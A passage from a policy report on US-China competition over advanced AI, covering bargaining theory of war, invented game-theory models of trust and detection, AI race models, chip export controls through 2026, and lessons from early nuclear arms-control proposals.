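In the security dilemma, states doubt each other's motives. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) showed that mistrust can arise even without that doubt. Fearon asked why rational states fight, since war is destructive and some peaceful settlement should leave both sides better off. One reason is that states hide their strength and can't easily reveal it. In 1904 Japan might have persuaded Russia to compromise by explaining how it planned to win a war, but revealing the plan could have spoiled it.

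The other main reason is the commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a deal to fighting but fail to make one because one of them will later have a reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. This often happens when power is shifting. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia could have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans, but Germany could not have relied on that promise because a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push harder there. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, but not that it was the only cause.

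An example with invented numbers shows how strong the temptation can be in his model. Two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values every later year at 90% of the year before, so the total is worth 10. One state has an even chance of winning a war now, but only a one-in-ten chance from next year on. Fighting now is worth 5 to it, minus the cost of the war. If it waits, the best it can expect is the full 1 this year and an average of 0.1 in each later year, which is worth 1.9 after the same discounting. It would therefore prefer war now if the war cost it less than 3.1, about a third of the stake.

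Superintelligence could shift power much faster than the Russian army did. Suppose Washington were close to building it and promised never to use it to coerce China. Beijing might believe the president and still expect him or a successor to use such a large advantage once America had it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this problem contributes to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds superintelligence. The losses from a nuclear war would far exceed a third of the value of almost anything states might fight over. The losses from sabotaging data centres might not, which helps explain why some strategists expect states to threaten it.

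Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a related bargain, in which the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement because each side loses by leaving it. But when being ahead brings high rewards, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither very wide nor very narrow.

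### How much trust holding back requires

A simple game, invented for this report along with its payoffs, illustrates how trust and detection interact. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the payoffs for one country, and the other faces the same ones.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 4 | 0 |
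| **Country races** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two governments that like mutual restraint best would still race if each thought the other only 60% likely to hold back.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together unless one of them runs off after a rabbit. Fearon doubts that two states would have much trouble with it, since they could talk. With these payoffs, though, a promise to hold back may be little evidence that a government intends to do so. Even a government that intends to race gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival holds back, so it would make the same promise as an honest government.

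Now add detection. If one country races alone, the other notices with probability *d* and starts racing too, and both get 2. Holding back while the rival races is now worth 2*d* on average, and racing alone is worth 3 − *d*. The trust needed falls to

*p* ≥ 2(1 − *d*) / (3 − *d*).

The result changes if racing alone is worth 5, more than mutual restraint. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Without detection, no amount of trust makes holding back pay. With detection, the condition becomes

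*p* ≥ 2(1 − *d*) / (1 + *d*),

which a country can meet only if *d* is at least one-third, and at exactly one-third it would have to be certain of its rival.

| Chance of detection | Trust needed if racing alone is worth 3 | Trust needed if racing alone is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | No level is enough |
| 20% | 57% | No level is enough |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 11% |

Much of the argument between supporters of a limit and supporters of primacy is about whether being the only one to race is worth more than mutual restraint. *Against racing to AGI* sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes it, arguing that people overestimate the prize and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence would cause a great-power conflict, and that even the winner would put its survival and political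 order at substantial risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Dodge and Hochberg, who want America to go as fast as possible, evidently value a lone lead more than mutual restraint.

The choice also depends on how much a country would lose if it were cheated, and Jervis thought that fear of being cheated drives the security dilemma more than anything else. If holding back while the rival cheats were worth 1 instead of 0, the trust needed without detection would fall from 67% to 50%. A country that can catch up quickly has less to lose by trusting its rival. For AI, keeping spare chips and skilled staff might make catching up easier, although they would also help the country break out of the agreement.

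The game leaves out a good deal:

- **More players.** With two rivals, if one racer is enough to ruin the bargain and the two decide independently, each must be about 82% likely to hold back without detection.
- **Firms.** A private company could race against its government's wishes or without its knowledge.
- **A decisive lead.** If racing alone were worth 20, the chance of detection would have to be at least 89%. Detection would also be useless if it came after the lead had become permanent.
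- **False alarms.** A mistaken report of cheating, like the bogus AI-written intelligence of spring 2026, could restart the race when nobody had cheated.

Governments also deal with each other repeatedly, and the prospect of future gains can give both sides a reason to keep their agreements. Fearon warns that this doesn't help when the first betrayal can eliminate the victim. He compares such rivals to two gunslingers, each of whom could shoot the other in the back.

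### What models of AI races find

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an influential early model of an AI race, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016. Each competitor has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid a disaster. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster hurts everyone equally, so each competitor has a reason to cut safety, and each cut encourages the others to do the same.

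In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, two states race for a dangerous technology, and a state ahead by *k* in net performance wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*mk*)).

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 10 and 99% if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety a little gives a state a much better chance of winning. Hostility also increases the danger, since losing to a bitter enemy is worse than losing to a friend.

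Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a lagging state will not use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of that work, a wider gap reduced the risk between mild rivals but increased it between bitter ones. If so, an American lead might make China more careful or more reckless, depending on how much China feared losing.

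A large shared danger does not reliably stop a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms may race forever when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, the players race however large the catastrophe would be.

The invented game shows how both results are possible. Suppose that if either country races, both also face an expected loss of *D*. Without detection, the trust needed is then 2/(3 + *D*), so a loss of 5 lowers it from 67% to 25%. But a government certain that its rival will race would race too, however large *D* is, because its own restraint wouldn't reduce this expected loss. Fear of AI therefore does little to help the countries reach an agreement unless each government believes that the other is also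 afraid.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested some of this reasoning on people. Participants' position in the race and their past dealings with rivals influenced how often they chose unsafe development, but their measured risk preferences did not significantly predict it. Some kept making unsafe choices even when they faced a substantial private risk. Laboratory volunteers are poor stand-ins for government leaders with access to intelligence, but the result suggests that replacing reckless leaders with cautious ones might not end a race.

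### When more information makes a race worse

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capabilities can intensify a race. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but if they learn that they are close, both cut safety in the hope of winning. In one of their simulations, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities was safer than secrecy when *m* was below 6 and more dangerous above that. At 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, so openness can become more dangerous than secrecy even when the leader is far from certain to win.

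The effect is clearest in the extreme case, where the better performer always wins and everybody knows the gap. The leader then chooses a level of safety equal to the gap divided by the level of hostility. If hostility is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a leader with a gap of 0.45 accepts a 50% risk of disaster, and a leader with a gap of 0.09 accepts a 90% risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two dangers with events of 1957. Nikita Khrushchev boasted, without proof, that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build more missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Credible information might have prevented that rush. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space, and the Americans hurried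 their own satellite into orbit four months later. The two cases are weak tests of the model because they happened in the same autumn and involved much the same rockets, so it is hard to tell which news caused which reaction.

American and Chinese AI systems are probably only months apart, and public tests regularly show the size of the gap. In this model, being able to see the gap is reassuring if a lead of a few months makes little difference. It would be dangerous if AI systems took over AI research and a short lead could become permanent.

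However, knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing whether it is keeping a promise. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model agreements, but they note that information can help states respond to each other's conduct where agreements are possible. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace. This is another reason to prefer checks that show only whether a state is within the limit.

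### The record of 2025 and 2026

Both governments have recent reasons to suspect each other. American agencies have accused Chinese developers of maliciously copying American models, and Beijing has accused Washington of wanting a monopoly. Beijing regards training on another model's outputs as a common technique, so the two sides disagree about what counts as theft as well as what happened.

Each side expects the other to spy, even when nobody has proved it, and this adds to the mistrust. Chow reports that even Jeannette Chu, who favours the talks partly for what they reveal about Chinese AI, spoke in July of learning how to "exploit" its vulnerabilities.

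Any promise might also not last. Jervis noted that leaders cannot bind their successors, and American policy on military AI has already changed with the president. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his understanding with Xi on military decisions is unwritten, so a successor could drop it without repealing anything. China has more continuity at the top, but its courts and press are not free to expose a government that breaks its word. Both governments have backed away from voluntary principles on military AI. After the Shenzhen summit, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said that new American curbs on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could strain the détente.

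Military relations have nonetheless been improving. The November talks covered crisis communications and encounters at sea, and The Korea Times reports that senior commanders have resumed contact after a two-year freeze. In September Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads American forces in the Indo-Pacific, met General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait. Washington had also been preparing visits to China by Pete Hegseth and Elbridge Colby.

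These meetings show that the two armed forces can talk while their governments argue about chips. They are weaker evidence of trust over AI, which was not reported as a topic. The memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, and the two-year freeze shows how easily such contacts can stop. Nothing in the public record suggests that either government sees a two-thirds chance that the other would hold back without being monitored, though outsiders cannot know their private estimates.

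### Whether trust has to come first

Rivals don't need much trust if they can catch cheating in time. In the invented game, a 90% chance of detection makes restraint worthwhile even for a government that thinks its rival only about 10% likely to comply. Detection might eventually be almost that reliable for a limit on very large training runs. Limits on autonomous weapons or cyberattacks would require governments to trust each other beforehand, because outsiders can see little of either. Such trust can be misplaced, as it was when the Soviet Union ran a secret germ-weapons programme while party to the treaty banning such weapons.

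Detection requires some trust, because inspectors may learn things they could use against their hosts. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that inspections don't have to balance openness and secrecy perfectly, since a race to superintelligence would harm states so much that they should accept some exposure. This argument should persuade governments that share the paper's view of the danger, but a government that expects to win the race safely has less reason to accept the exposure.

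Jervis suggested dividing one large bargain into a series of small ones. At each step, each side can see whether the other has cooperated, and it loses little if the other has not. For AI, governments might first exchange lists of new chips, then allow visits to a few data centres, and only later accept a cap on training. Trust would then develop as they carried out the agreement. The method is weaker if one late step matters far more than the rest, because a state could cooperate on the earlier steps in order to cheat on that one.

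Jervis conceded that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a state will not turn aggressive later. The same limit applies to Fearon's commitment problem, since inspectors can show what a state is doing today but not what it would do with a decisive advantage. Jervis thought cooperation was easiest when a state would suffer little from being cheated but a lot if the whole arrangement collapsed. For AI, this favours limits that apply well before anyone is close to a decisive lead, while a cheated side could still catch up.

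## How deglobalisation changes incentives and leverage

Jervis expected rivals to cooperate most easily when they would lose a lot if the arrangement collapsed. Trade is one of the things they could lose, and it gives each government goods to offer or withhold. Trade in AI chips also lets outsiders estimate how much computing power a country is acquiring. Deglobalisation could take all of this away, but so far it has gone much further between the United States and China than in the world as a whole.

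### Less trade between rivals, more trade overall

Global trade in goods and services grew by $2.5 trillion in 2025, to $35 trillion, according to Digital Watch's *UNCTAD report notes global trade growth alongside increasing fragmentation risks*, which draws on the UN trade and development body (UNCTAD). Trade between the United States and China fell by about a quarter that year. UNCTAD's *Global Trade Update (April 2026)* puts the decline at about $170 billion, roughly 0.5% of world trade.

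Companies rerouted much of this trade. The World Trade Organization (WTO, 2026) reports that American imports from China fell by 29% in 2025, but China sent more goods to Asia, Africa and Latin America. UNCTAD describes Vietnam, Indonesia, Cambodia and Egypt as "connector economies", which often serve as logistics hubs or assembly points. If a Vietnamese factory puts Chinese parts into a product for American shops, the United States still depends on China, though less visibly. Direct trade figures therefore probably overstate how far the two economies have separated.

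The WTO has looked for a wider split by dividing countries into two blocs based on their votes in the UN General Assembly, as TRENDS MENA explains. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, trade within the blocs grew faster than trade between them. The gap steadied in 2023 and 2024 and widened again in 2025, largely because of the United States and China. By October 2026 the WTO found that the gap was no longer widening, according to The Business Times' *WTO lifts goods trade forecast on AI boom but cuts services outlook* (2026). The WTO expected the volume of goods trade to grow by 3.9% in 2026. SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth of 4.6% in world trade volume.

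The WTO attributes 47% of the increase in the value of goods trade in the first half of 2026 to AI-enabling goods, such as chips and the equipment to make them. Zee News' *IMF की बड़ी चेतावनी* (2026) reports IMF estimates that the United States and China account for more than 75% of net imports of AI computing hardware, and that about 62% of the world's trade in advanced chips comes from Taiwan and South Korea. The United States and China are buying less from each other while relying on the same few suppliers.

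Governments are also putting up more barriers. The value of imports facing new tariffs and similar measures more than quadrupled in the year to mid-October 2025, according to the WTO's *Large increase in new tariffs but also measures to ease global trade* (2025). Washington has proposed rules that would extend its limits on American investment in China. But many companies still have a lot to lose there. China's commerce ministry cites a 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council in which 95% of the American companies surveyed called their Chinese operations important to their global competitiveness (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*). The council's members have a stake in China, so the figure is weak evidence about American business in general.

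### Who can cut off whom

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence* explains how governments use economic ties as weapons. Many global networks run through a few hubs, because it is cheapest to use the hub that everybody else uses. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their examples is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. The United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money after the attacks of September 2001, and later pressed for Iranian banks to be expelled.

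Chip production has several such hubs.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Governments with most power over supply |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia and other American companies | United States |
| Lithography, which prints circuits on silicon | ASML, a Dutch company and the only seller of the most advanced machines | Netherlands and United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan and United States |
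| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, Micron of the United States | South Korea and United States |
| Rare-earth refining | Chinese companies | China |

The United States has power over almost every stage of the chip supply chain because it claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC needs American equipment, so Washington can tell it which customers to refuse. China has the most leverage over raw materials, since it refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets in cars, missiles and factory machinery.

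### Four years of export controls

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting China's access to advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chip-making equipment. According to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), it also limited what Americans could do to help Chinese chip production anywhere in the world. The bureau's stated aim was to keep China from getting the chips needed for advanced weapons and military AI, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023).

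A year later the bureau closed some gaps. It required licences for any chip that scored 4,800 or more on "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure based on how much arithmetic the chip can do. It set a lower threshold for small, densely packed chips, so that buyers could not combine many of them to match a banned one. It also extended the controls to more countries, because Chinese companies had been buying through third parties.

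In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a law firm's guide, says the aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry. This aim is much broader than keeping chips away from the Chinese army, and it supports Beijing's complaint that Washington wants to hold back China's whole economy.

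The Biden administration's last major step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere and also controlled the weights of advanced models. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that some allies and small orders were exempt, and that Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating American law (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025)). SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reports that China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. A company in a third country could therefore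 break one government's law by obeying the other.

The contest then spread to rare earths. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklists to any company at least half owned by blacklisted companies, a measure known as the Affiliates Rule (Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025)). Ten days later China announced new licence requirements for rare earths, which covered even foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, China postponed its new requirements for a year, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026.

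The Busan truce is probably the best recent example of mutual restraint between the United States and China. Each gave up a measure that would have hurt the other, and each could quickly retaliate if the other cheated. Neither side needed inspectors, because companies notice within weeks when a government stops granting export licences. An AI limit would be harder to keep, because a secret training run doesn't interrupt foreign companies' supplies and so could go unnoticed.

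In January 2026 Washington loosened its controls on chips themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences for China with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips. An H200 scores about 16,000 on total processing performance (TPP), more than three times the 2023 threshold for export controls. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to American customers, and the buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely.

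In June Washington applied export controls to models as well as chips, and Anthropic withdrew Mythos and Fable from public release. Foreign customers learned that they could lose an American model at short notice, even if their use of it was harmless. In November the administration formally abolished the Biden-era control on model weights, which it had never enforced. Access to American models now seems to depend more on decisions about particular companies than on a published rule, which makes it harder for other governments to rely on an offer of access.

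### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips found they could rent them abroad. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years. Meta had roughly that much worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel thought much of Malaysia's new capacity served ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and other Chinese firms.

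On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", in the department's words as quoted in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of remote computing to companies based in China, Russia or any of 20 other countries. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

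The threshold is low enough that the rule restricts much more than frontier training. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 750 H100s would need 39 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The rule can also apply to chips already in place if their owner begins renting them to Chinese customers (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Data centres that already served such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because the US government sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere.

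The rule also contains a small exemption for benign use. Data centres need no licence for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to customers, provided that the chips do nothing else and the operator files a report. Systems with generative models don't qualify, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). The exemption is workable because it covers one familiar kind of software, but it has odd results. A Chinese shopping site can rent unlimited chips to recommend shoes, while a data centre would need a licence to supply the same chips to Chinese cancer researchers. Officials could grant one, since they will review applications case by case.

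According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the Commerce Department also said that part of the restriction was not new, because its 2023 rule already covered overseas chips whose main remote user was a Chinese company. The department advises firms that read the rule more narrowly to report their own violations. Beijing could reasonably wonder how Washington would interpret an AI agreement three years after signing it.

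China's commerce ministry objected the next day that the United States had "abused export controls" and departed from what the two presidents had agreed (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). The foreign ministry called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). Both ministries threatened an unspecified response. On 1 December the commerce ministry listed the rule among American measures taken since Busan, along with sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets.

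### Leverage that weakens with use

Export controls let Washington collect information as well as refuse sales. Under the November rule, exporters must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Inspectors checking a cap on compute would want much the same records. For now the American rule helps only one side, because Washington learns about chips that Chinese companies rent while Beijing learns nothing about American data centres. A shared register could build on these records if both governments contributed to it.

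The method works only for chips that pass through the hubs. Most of the world's AI chips still do, because Huawei makes so few. But every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to switch to Huawei's chips, as DeepSeek is doing. If China could fill its data centres from its own factories, foreign suppliers could no longer tell anyone how many chips it had. Washington would also have little left to offer, because China would gain little from access to American chips if it could make equivalents.

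The weak response to the H200 offer suggests that this is already happening to some extent. Chinese companies have ordered few of these chips, although they are much better than most of what China can make in quantity. Beijing may want to guarantee customers for its own chip makers. Buyers may also fear that Washington will stop granting licences after they have built their systems around Nvidia's products. Or they may have preferred to rent newer chips in South-East Asia. The November rule offers a rough test, because orders should rise in 2027 if renting was the main reason. If buyers mostly fear losing the supply, Washington has a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described, and only a promise that outlasts one administration would make its chips valuable in a bargain.

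A shortage of chips could make China readier to accept limits on AI, as supporters of export controls hope, because a country that is falling behind gains from a rule that slows the leader. So far, though, China has mainly responded by threatening or imposing controls of its own. The rare-earth dispute ended in a truce over trade restrictions, without any limit on AI. Export controls can also make the United States less interested in a bargain, because the wider its lead, the more it gives up by accepting a common cap. Trump has given that lead as his reason for avoiding guardrails.

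Export controls also strengthen some Chinese observers' suspicion that a limit on training is meant to preserve the American lead. American negotiators could address it by accepting the same inspections in Virginia as in Guizhou, or by easing chip controls as China opened its data centres. Assurances that they do not want to contain China would be less convincing while the November rule is in force.

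Cutting off a rival's supplies can also be dangerous. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington stopped the supply in the summer of 1941, and Japanese leaders chose to go to war within months. Chips are a less urgent need, because they keep working for years after delivery. But China and the United States both depend on chip factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. As each country builds more of its own factories, a war over the island would do less damage to its economy, and so it would have less economic reason to avoid one.

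### The trade truce and the AI talks

The AI dialogue began as part of a trade negotiation. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the presidents' earlier meetings in 2026 had produced a US$30 billion framework for cutting tariffs, bodies to manage trade and investment, better communication about AI risks, and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. The new Board of Trade first met, by video, on 13 November. These contacts helped the AI talks by giving senior officials regular reasons to meet and a list of results to announce.

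There is little sign that the two countries exchanged trade concessions for promises on AI. Even if the tariff framework covers $30 billion of goods a year, that is less than a fifth of the trade they lost in 2025. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade is easier to settle than AI or chips, and that starting with something easy could build trust. But trust built through soybean deals may not carry over to data centres, where cheating is much harder to detect.

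A clearer test of whether the chip dispute would damage the AI talks came in November. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported fears that the new rule would overshadow the Shenzhen summit and affect the first AI dialogue. Three days after the rule came out, Trump and Xi still discussed human control of military AI, and Bessent announced an understanding. This suggests that the two governments can keep talking about safety while they fight over hardware. But it was a mild test, because neither government had to give anything up for the understanding. A chip dispute would matter more in negotiations over a compute cap, because chips would be the subject.

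Bessent has led the American side in setting up the AI channel, and his department helped write the November rule. He is therefore well placed to trade access to chips for Chinese concessions on safety, if Trump ever wanted such a deal. But his two roles also give Chinese officials a reason to treat questions about AI risks as part of the effort to restrict their industry.

Tying the incident channel to the trade truce would be risky. If the truce lapsed in January and tariffs rose again, China might stop answering calls about AI in protest, just when both governments had more reason to misread an accident. He Weiwen, a Chinese trade expert, told Global Times that economic ties anchor the whole relationship. The channel needs to work even when those ties fail, so it would be safer for the two governments to agree in advance to keep it open during trade disputes.

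### Arms control between countries that barely traded

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their main arms treaties while trading very little. Throughout the Cold War, Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. Richard Nixon did use trade to improve relations, and in 1972 the two countries agreed large grain sales and a trade agreement as well as their first missile agreements. But in 1974 Congress made normal trade terms depend on freer emigration for Soviet citizens, and Moscow abandoned the trade agreement. The arms talks continued, and the two governments signed another missile treaty in 1979.

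The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is an even clearer case. That spring Washington learned that a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba had broken CoCom rules by selling the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In December Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty anyway. They had reasons independent of trade to limit missiles, including the danger of nuclear war and the cost of the arms race.

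Close trade has not been enough to secure arms control. Britain and Germany were important customers for each other before 1914, but they failed to agree to limit their naval race. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and Britain refused. Trade probably gives countries more to lose from a breakdown without settling the dispute that makes them arm.

Deglobalisation therefore doesn't rule out an agreement on AI if leaders fear AI as much as Reagan and Gorbachev feared nuclear war. But verification would be harder than it was with the Soviet Union. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos whether or not the two countries traded, but they can't count chips inside a building. Sales records from a few foreign suppliers are among the best substitutes. If Washington and Beijing ever want to cap compute, they would find it easier to start a chip register while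 most AI chips still come from Taiwan. Once China can supply itself, a register would depend on inspectors getting into Chinese chip factories.

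## What nuclear agreements show about permitting civilian use

Governments have let foreign inspectors into nuclear plants since the early 1960s, so there is a precedent for inspecting sensitive sites such as chip factories. Most of these inspectors have come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Their work is part of the longest attempt yet to permit a technology's benign uses and forbid the rest. There are still only nine nuclear-armed states, but governments have found it much easier to count dangerous material than to agree on what someone intends to do with it.

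### Sorting the safe from the dangerous

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the American secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study the international control of atomic energy. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote its plan. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the consultants assumed that inspections would not be enough if governments ran their own plants for making bomb material. They proposed that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, should own all such plants and leave safer work to governments and companies.

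*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed a line between dangerous and safe nuclear activities that was meant to depend on physics rather than on anyone's intentions. It called an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though it is many steps removed from a finished bomb. Radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors counted as safe.

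Power reactors were a marginal case, which the consultants thought safe under light supervision if the fuel was "denatured", meaning mixed with something that made it unsuitable for bombs. A state that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. But only dangerous plants could produce the fuel, and those plants would generate about as much electricity as the safe reactors, so a large part of even a wholly peaceful nuclear industry would be dangerous.

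Uranium-235 can be denatured by diluting it with ordinary uranium, and most power reactors now run on the result, but there is no practical equivalent for plutonium. Zaidi and Dafoe's remark that denaturing turned out to be technically impossible is therefore slightly too harsh. The consultants had expected to get something wrong, and wrote that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed" and that the agency would have to keep re-examining it. A compute cap for AI would need the same continuing review.

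### Why neither side would go first

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. His version would have left mining and refining to private industry and stopped any country from using its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons. The two plans put the main steps in nearly opposite orders.

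| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | A survey of the world's uranium, including Soviet deposits | A ban on making, holding or using atomic weapons |
| Middle steps | The United States hands over its knowledge, plants and bomb material | States destroy all atomic weapons within three months |
| Last steps | The United States gives up its finished weapons | Governments consider how to check compliance |
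| Punishment | No veto | Veto kept; each state punishes violators under its own law |

The American plan would have let foreign staff into the Soviet Union long before the United States gave up any bombs, according to the IAEA's account. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn where Soviet uranium was and then abandon the process with little to lose. The Soviet sequence was just as one-sided. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the American energy department, Gromyko wanted to consider measures to ensure compliance only after the ban was in effect, so the United States would have destroyed the world's only atomic bombs with only a promise in return.

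The two sides also argued at length about the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless, because the only real penalty for a great power that broke the agreement would have been the threat of war.

In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council. A better order of steps might not have saved it. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the Americans had given up hope and both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister were not convinced an agreement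 was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

An AI agreement could easily run into the same problem. If China had to declare all its data centres while American companies kept their existing models, Chinese officials could fairly compare the agreement to the uranium survey. Both countries could instead declare the same kinds of chips on the same day. Neither would then have to expose itself first, though their positions would still be unequal.

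### Atoms for Peace and the treaty's bargain

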